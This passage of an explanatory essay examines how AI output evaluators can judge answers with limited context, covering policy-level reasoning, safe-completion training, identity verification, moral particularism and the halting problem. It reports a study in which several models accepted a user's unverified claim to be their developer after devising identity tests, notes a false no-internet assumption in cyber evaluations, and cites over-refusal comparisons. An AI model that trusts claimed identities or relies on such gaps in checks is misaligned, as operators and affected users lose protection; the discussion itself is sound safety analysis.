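Circular conditions are another danger. If an evaluator approves a prescription on condition that a pharmacist checks it, and the pharmacist lets it through because the evaluator approved it, then nobody has checked the dose.

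A *safety case* uses conditions on a larger scale. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Elasky and colleagues discuss a safety case, sketched by other researchers in 2025, for the claim that debate training can help produce honest systems. The case depends on the assumption that debate supplies a trustworthy reward, and on others about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments. Elasky and colleagues tested a narrow part of the first assumption: whether debate gives a weak judge more accurate labels on tasks with checkable answers. Their mixed results show why it helps to state each assumption separately.

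### One message from a thousand people

An evaluator can ask whether an answer is the best one to give everyone who might send the same message, instead of whether it suits this user. *Claude’s Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, recommends this approach. Anthropic writes that "Claude’s decisions about how to respond are more like *policies* than individual choices."

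In one of the document's examples, 1,000 people ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should probably say which chemicals to keep apart and why. Claude should be more hesitant if someone asks for detailed instructions for making such gases, because that wording more clearly suggests harm.

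Whether to answer a request depends on how much harm the answer could do, as well as on the proportion of senders who would misuse it. Anthropic says that some tasks may be too dangerous even if only one sender in a million could use them to harm others, while other tasks are fine even if most senders intend harm. If one sender in a million would use an answer to kill 10,000 people, giving that answer would cause an expected ten deaths for every thousand senders. Under this approach, Claude can refuse a dangerous request even when the person asking is honest.

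Let m be the message and everything else the model can see, and let U(r, w) be the value of response r in situation w. The best policy is the response with the highest average value over the people who might have sent m:

r* = argmax Σ P(w | m) × U(r, w)

The evaluator needs the transcript and an estimate of who sends such messages and how each response would affect them, but it doesn't need to know which of them sent this one. On a given service, every copy of the message m has the same best response, so the two fasters are no longer twin cases.

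The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimate, and the proportions can change. If a chatbot becomes known for explaining how to make dangerous gases, more people who want to make them may start using it. Operators can also change the proportions by checking users. For example, the constitution allows an operator that has confirmed medical supervision to switch on dietary advice beyond the usual safety limits.

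### Best on average and wrong for some

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot how to get more potassium. Potassium-rich foods are fine for 980 of them and dangerous for the other 20, who have advanced kidney disease. The table gives invented values for three answers.

| Answer | 980 healthy users | 20 users with kidney disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of foods | +980 | −400 | 580 |
| The list, with a warning first | +931 | −100 | 831 |
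| "See a doctor first" | +196 | +4 | 200 |

The list with a warning is the best policy by a wide margin. But some people with kidney disease will ignore the warning, so users with kidney disease as a group lose 100 points under this policy, whereas they would gain 4 if the chatbot sent them to a doctor. The harm doesn't fall at random, since medical records identify these users. A developer could truthfully report that the chatbot followed the best policy all 1,000 times, even though this group bore nearly all the harm.

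### Judging the answer instead of the asker

OpenAI narrowed the question in another way. It had trained earlier models to decide whether a request was harmful and then either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how fragile this approach was by comparing two requests for the same details about igniting a firework compound. OpenAI's o3 answered the one worded like a technical exercise and refused the one that openly asked how to light the compound from a distance.

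The newer method, *safe-completion* training, asks how much harm the answer itself could enable. A reward model gives each answer a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both from 0 to 1, and multiplies them:

r = h × s

For example, a detailed recipe with h = 1 and s = 0 gets a reward of 0, a bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, and a general overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6. Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal and offering safer alternatives, so the model can earn reward without fulfilling the request. Both scores depend only on the prompt and the final answer, so the verdict supervenes on the transcript by design.

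Intent is still part of the standard. If a user writes that they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would otherwise provide. But the method no longer requires guessing the intent of users who don't mention it.

OpenAI used the method for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, and compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policies, rated answers to 2,000 prompts from ChatGPT users.

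| Models | Answers rated safe | Comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Across about 9,000 prompts, an automated grader rated GPT-5 Thinking safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on requests with both good and bad uses, and by 10 points on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of them carried moderate or high potential harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

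The experimental pair is better evidence for the method than the comparison between o3 and GPT-5, because those two models differ in many other ways. In the experimental pair, safety improved on requests with both good and bad uses and stayed about the same on other requests, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. These ratings concern the text of the answers, and nobody checked what users did with those answers.

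The method works well when more detail would make an answer more dangerous. An overview of firework regulations is of little use to an attacker, though a professional who needs exact figures also has to look elsewhere. The method helps much less with a phishing email, which contains no dangerous detail to remove, or with fasting advice that is harmful only because the reader is ill. Later work still aims to make refusals useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, doesn't change which requests are refused but steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

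### Does a narrower question change the subject?

Someone who became ill after following the potassium advice might object that these approaches don't address whether the advice was safe for her. The developer could reply that it was the best answer for people who send such messages, or that the text contained nothing forbidden, but either could be true even if the advice was unsafe for her.

The objection is correct about the original question, which still has its own verdict. But a chatbot that can't tell which of the 1,000 users is asking can't follow the instruction "give the safe answer to each of them, and the full list to everyone else", though it can follow a policy. So it is fair to judge the policy when the question is how the chatbot should have responded with the information it had.

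This defence is weaker if the chatbot could easily have got the missing fact. Suppose it first asks all 1,000 people whether they have kidney disease, with 0.02 points deducted for each question, and everyone answers accurately. It can then give the full list to the 980 healthy users and send the other 20 to a doctor, for a total of 984 − 20 = 964 points. The list with a warning scored 831, so it was the best policy only among those that didn't include asking.

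## Whether any bounded amount of context is enough

One accurate answer about kidney disease was enough to separate the two groups who asked about potassium. A general form for users or operators would tell an evaluator enough only if it covered every fact that matters and people filled it in correctly. Meeting those two conditions is a bigger obstacle than the form's length.

### One bit would be enough

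An evaluator that either approves or withholds approval needs only one bit of context to make the right decision. Let b(w) be 1 if situation w has a positive verdict and 0 if it doesn't. Two situations with the same transcript and the same b always have the same verdict, so the verdict supervenes on the transcript plus this bit. This holds for any standard, however complicated.

The bits also take up very little space. In the herbal-remedy example, 30 of 1,000 users came to harm. There are fewer than 2¹⁹¹ ways to choose 30 people from 1,000, so 191 bits are enough to identify them. That fits in 24 bytes, the same space as 24 letters of plain English text.

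But somebody has to work out each bit first, and doing so is the whole evaluation. The useful questions are which facts that person has to consult and why the evaluator should believe the result.

### "I am a doctor"

Suppose a user asks for the largest dose of a sedative that a patient can tolerate, and adds "I am a doctor". Anyone can type that, and anyone can tell an agent that they own the servers they want it to attack. The evaluator sees the claim, but whether it is true still depends on facts the evaluator can't see.

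The claim to be a doctor is some evidence, at least at first. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people who ask about the sedative are doctors. If 40 of the doctors mention their job and 9 of the others falsely claim to be doctors, 82% of the claims are true. Once people learn that the claim gets them an answer, all 100 doctors may make it, along with 450 of the others. Then only 18% of the claims would be true.

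Further questions in the same conversation may not establish who the user is. In a small study, *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026), a user claimed to be the developer of each of five language models. All five rejected the bare claim. But when the user asked them to devise an identity test, three accepted the claim because of detailed technical answers, although they never received a login or an employee record. At least two of the three maintained that this gave the user no new access. Abbas and Xu conclude that applications should take a user's identity only from a component outside the model. That seems right even if models rarely make this mistake, because knowing how a system works doesn't prove that the user is its developer.

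### Where the checking stops

Some companies check records instead of relying on users' claims. In April 2026, Optometry Times' *New version of ChatGPT launches for clinicians* (2026) reported that OpenAI had introduced a free version of ChatGPT for verified clinicians in the United States. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, clinicians need a National Provider Identifier (a US number for healthcare providers) and a licence that an outside firm can verify. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a test of customer-service agents, similarly requires the agent to confirm two of the customer's date of birth, email, phone number and address before discussing an account. A full name or user ID is not enough.

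But a record is also a report, and it often relies on other reports. A licence check relies on a medical board's register, which relies on a university's list of graduates. A valid licence also doesn't prove that the person typing is the doctor it names, and a thief with a customer's wallet may know the customer's address and date of birth. Sensors don't rely on what people say, since a glucose monitor measures the sugar in somebody's body and a network monitor records the traffic on a cable. Still, the glucose monitor may be on a different person, and some of the network's traffic may travel over a cable that isn't monitored.

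The regress ends where the evaluator's designers decide to trust a record or a sensor. Its verdicts are then sound only if that source is accurate, as was true for the clinic whose doctor checked every user. The approval is therefore conditional, for example "acceptable if the register is accurate".

Relying on a register is still much better than trusting the user. Its keepers gain nothing from a particular request for a sedative dose, and others can measure how often it is wrong. A second register helps if its errors are independent of the first's. Two registers that are each wrong about 1 person in 100 will both be wrong about the same person in 1 case in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but in about 1 case in 100 if they copied the same form.

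### A fact that reverses the verdict

Even if every fact on the form is true, the form may omit one that reverses the verdict. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman with diabetes to drink a glass of orange juice. This is poor advice if her blood sugar is high. It is good advice if her blood sugar is dangerously low, unless she is too drowsy to swallow safely and could choke. An agent that deletes 5,000 customer files seems to have made a serious mistake, but the deletion was right if those customers had asked the company to erase their data. It was still wrong if a court had ordered the company to keep the files, unless the court had lifted the order that morning.

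The philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds *holism about reasons*, the view that a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. He thinks this is true of reasons in general, though he allows that a few might never vary. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he gives the example of something that looks red. Normally, that is a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue.

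Adding exceptions doesn't obviously solve the problem. A promise is a reason to act unless the act is immoral or the promise was made under threat, and Dancy sees no obvious end to the exceptions. *Turning on Default Reasons* (McKeever and Ridge 2007) quotes his claim that "there is no limit" to the properties that can sometimes be important. It also quotes Margaret Little, who holds that even shoelace colour can matter in the right story. If Dancy and Little are right, no form could list every fact that might affect the verdict.

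But holism alone doesn't lead to an endless list. Consider a staircase light with one switch at the top and one at the bottom. Whether "up" at the bottom means the light is on depends on the top switch, and flipping either switch reverses what the other's position means. Yet if the bulb works, the two positions together determine whether the light is on.

Richard Holton uses compost as an example in his half of Cullity and Holton (2002), *Particularism and Moral Theory*. Alkaline material is good for a heap that is too acidic and bad for one that is already alkaline, but a gardener can still write a finite set of rules for the heap. Holton concludes that *particularists*, who deny that any finite set of principles captures ethics, need the further premise that infinitely many considerations can matter.

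McKeever and Ridge reject that premise. They argue in *Principled Ethics* that the number of reasons is finite, according to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. The reviewer suggests that a particularist could build endlessness into the definition of holism. That would restore the link between holism and particularism, but only by assuming the point in dispute.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) summarises the argument for a finite list of relevant considerations. The argument is that wise people can reliably judge new cases, which would be impossible unless a finite number of considerations affected one another in regular ways. Critics answer that this overstates how far practical wisdom extends, and that it can fail in completely new circumstances.

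Even if McKeever and Ridge are right, their view helps an evaluator less than it might seem to. If a pharmacist is right 999 times in 1,000, that is good evidence that a few facts are usually enough, but a sound evaluator can't approve the one dangerous case in 1,000. A finite list can also be enormous. 2,000 medicines form about 2 million pairs and 1.3 billion groups of three, any of which might interact.

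Crisp (2007) objects in *Ethics without reasons?* that Dancy's examples concern reasons that are not ultimate. In the orange juice example, danger to the woman's health always counts against the advice, and only the effect of the juice changes. But a fixed ultimate reason doesn't limit the facts that an evaluator needs. McKeever and Ridge point out that a utilitarian, with a single unchanging principle, can agree that shoelace colour matters when it affects the consequences. Likewise, the verdict under a standard that forbids only harm can depend on any fact that could lead to harm. The evaluator's problem therefore remains even if Dancy is wrong about reasons.

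### Reasons that hold by default

Dancy's view seems to put killing and shoelace colour on the same level, since either can matter or not. To avoid this, he distinguishes reasons that "arrive switched on" from those that some other fact has to switch on. Pain counts against an action by default, and counts in favour only if something explains why, such as its being part of an athletic achievement. In his half of *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Garrett Cullity describes similar *presumptive reasons*, which count unless something undermines them. Enjoyment is a presumptive reason to do something, but malicious enjoyment is not a good reason.

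An evaluator could follow the same pattern, approving the usual dose of a medicine unless it sees an exception and rejecting an attack on a server unless it sees permission.

McKeever and Ridge argue against an underlying distinction between the conditions a case depends on and the facts that would defeat it. If an allergy would defeat the case for the usual dose, then that case depends on the patient not having the allergy. "Acceptable unless the patient is allergic" and "acceptable if the patient is not allergic" depend on the same fact. McKeever and Ridge find a purely pragmatic version of the distinction more defensible.

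An evaluator's default determines which error it makes when a fact is missing. If it approves the usual dose by default, it will approve that dose for a patient with an unrecorded allergy, so it isn't sound. If it rejects attacks by default, it will reject an acceptable attack whose permission wasn't recorded, so it isn't complete. But it approves an attack when the record shows permission and no withdrawal, so it can approve a real intrusion if the owner's withdrawal of permission wasn't recorded.

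### The claim that nothing else matters

The staircase light also needed power and an intact cable. Facts about the switches don't rule out a power cut unless one of them implies that the power was on.

Chalmers and Jackson (2001) deal with this problem for the whole world in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*. They ask whether P, a complete description of the world's microphysics, implies ordinary truths such as the boiling point of water. P doesn't imply that there are no angels, because a world with the same particles plus an angel also fits P.

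They therefore add a "that's-all" statement, T. World W₁ *outstrips* world W₂ if W₁ contains a duplicate of W₂ as a proper part and the reverse isn't true. T is the claim that the actual world is minimal, meaning it fits P and outstrips no other world that fits P. A world with an angel outstrips the same world without the angel, so P and T together imply that there are no angels.

A list of medicines has the same gap. It can correctly say that a patient takes ibuprofen and metformin but omit a blood thinner from another clinic. To conclude that there is no dangerous interaction, the evaluator also needs to know that the patient takes nothing else. Likewise, a list of the machines an agent can reach doesn't imply that the agent can't also reach the internet.

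The extra claim is only a few words long, however long the list is. Chalmers and Jackson can stipulate T because they want to know what follows from a complete description. But an evaluator has to find out whether its own version of T is true, and that version is a claim about everything the list leaves out.

Holton puts a similar clause, "That's it", into moral arguments. If an argument is deductively valid, adding a premise can't make it invalid. So "the answer recommends aspirin for a headache, therefore it is acceptable" can't be valid if "the patient takes blood thinners" would overturn it. Holton's method turns it into this argument:

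1. The answer recommends aspirin for a headache.
2. If an answer recommends aspirin for a headache, and that's it, the answer is acceptable.
3. That's it.
4. Therefore, the answer is acceptable.

If the patient takes blood thinners, the argument is still valid but premise 3 is false. "That's it" means that no further true principles and facts supersede the ones in the argument. Gomes (2007), in *Princípios morais, argumentação e particularismo*, objects that the idea is viciously circular. Holton admits that he defines "That's it" and "supersede" partly in terms of each other, but considers this harmless. He also accepts that if infinitely many facts and principles could matter, nobody can be certain that "That's it" is true, which is a larger difficulty for an evaluator.

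The clause is easier to support if something would have recorded or blocked the missing fact. If every medicine on a hospital ward comes from one locked cabinet that logs each withdrawal, the lack of an entry is good evidence that the staff didn't give the medicine. If a firewall blocks all but 12 addresses and is the only route out of a network, an agent inside can't have reached any other address. But "the only cabinet" and "the only route" are also that's-all claims, and such claims can be false. In Anthropic's cyber evaluations, the claim that the machines had no internet access was false.

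### How far causes reach

Nothing travels faster than light, so anything that will affect a patient in the next 24 hours is now within about 26 billion kilometres of them. The atom near a distant star in Kim's objection is much too far away to have an effect in that time. Leaving chance aside, the facts in that region determine whether a medicine harms the patient within a day, as regional supervenience requires. But the region contains the whole Earth, so the limit doesn't help anyone design a form.

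It helps even less with the payroll server, because permission isn't a physical influence. Suppose the company that agreed to a test sells the server at noon and the permission ends with the sale. An attack one second later is unauthorised, even if nothing about the machine has changed and the news hasn't reached the agent.

Many effects fade over time. Suppose the amount of a drug in the body halves every six hours. Over three days it halves 12 times, which leaves 1/4,096 of the original amount. If the patient had no more than 4,096 mg in their body three days ago, at most 1 mg of it remains. An evaluator that knows every dose since then can work out the current amount to within 1 mg.

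Suppose the safe limit is 400 mg. The evaluator can soundly approve another dose if the doses it knows about, including the new one, bring the total to no more than 399 mg. In general, let a be the amount from known doses, ε the most that could remain from unknown ones, and L the limit:

- approve if a + ε ≤ L
- reject if a > L
- otherwise, say "cannot tell"

The margin is necessary because even a tiny leftover amount can change the verdict when the total is close to the limit.

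Other effects last. A childhood allergy may still be dangerous 50 years later. An agent's temporary login may expire within an hour, but a password it leaked will work until someone changes it. An evaluator can ignore old facts only if it has good evidence that their effects fade.

### Writing the list into the standard

The surest way to limit the relevant facts is to name them in the standard. A hospital could define an acceptable dose as one that suits the patient's recorded age, weight, kidney function, allergies and current medicines. A company could define an acceptable attack as one on an address that was on a signed list when the run began. If the owner sells the server during the run, the verdict stays the same. The that's-all claim is then true by definition, because no other fact counts. As with an evidence-based standard, the verdict depends on information that someone could have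 had at the time.

The patient still cares whether the dose is harmful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes principles that explain why actions are right from guides that people can follow. For an investor, "buy low and sell high" defines success, but "have a diversified portfolio" is much easier to act on. The hospital's list is a guide aimed at the patient's health. If an unlisted condition injures someone, the hospital can add that condition. The list is always finite, but the hospital can't prove that it is complete.

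A bounded set of facts can settle whether an output follows a guide. It can also let an evaluator judge actual harm with a low error rate. But to guarantee that approved outputs are harmless, the evaluator must also assume that no fact outside the set would make one harmful.

### When the evaluator has all the facts

The supervenience condition guarantees that a correct rule exists, but not that any program can carry it out. The standard example is the halting problem. A program that uses no random numbers either stops on a given input or runs forever, and its text and input settle which. The verdict therefore supervenes on two files that an evaluator can read in full. Yet no algorithm gives the right answer for every program, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. The usual proof is short:

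1. Suppose a program H always correctly determines whether program p stops on input x.
2. Write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text. If H answers "yes", D runs forever. If H answers "no", D stops.
3. Run D on its own text. If H answers that D stops, D runs forever, and if H answers that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

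The same limit applies to safety questions about software. Suppose an insulin pump's controller runs some harmless calculation q and then releases an overdose. The overdose happens if and only if q halts, so a checker that flagged every dangerous controller and no safe ones would solve the halting problem. The same is true of a checker for agents' code, since a script could run q and then delete the payroll file.

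The theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but people can easily see that many short programs stop. It also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so without outside input it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat forever. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, so waiting for a repeat is usually hopeless.

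Holton expects a similar limit in ethics. Moral arguments probably need at least first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", and no general procedure can decide which arguments in that logic are valid. He also compares particularism to Kurt Gödel's result about arithmetic. The truths of arithmetic can't vary, so they supervene on anything at all, yet no finite set of principles implies all and only those truths.

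Programmers deal with these limits by using checkers that are sound but incomplete, meaning that they never accept a program that would make the kind of error they check for, but they reject some harmless programs. A *type checker* examines a program before it runs and looks for operations on the wrong kind of data, such as adding a number to a word. The instruction "If 1 = 1, print 5 + 2; otherwise, print 5 + 'cat'" never fails, because the second part never runs. A typical type checker still rejects it, because it checks both parts without working out which one will run.

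An evaluator that withholds the fasting answer from a healthy adult also rejects something harmless, but because it lacks a fact, whereas the type checker already has the whole program. A better type checker could work out that 1 = 1 and accept the example, but it would still reject some other harmless program.

Engineers can also change the system to give the evaluator an easier question. If a mechanical stop prevents the insulin pump from releasing more than a safe amount, the evaluator has to check that the stop works, rather than predict what the controller will do. If an agent's account has no permission to delete the payroll file, the evaluator has to check that the permission setting works, rather than analyse every script the agent writes. In both cases, it also has to check that there is no way around the safeguard.
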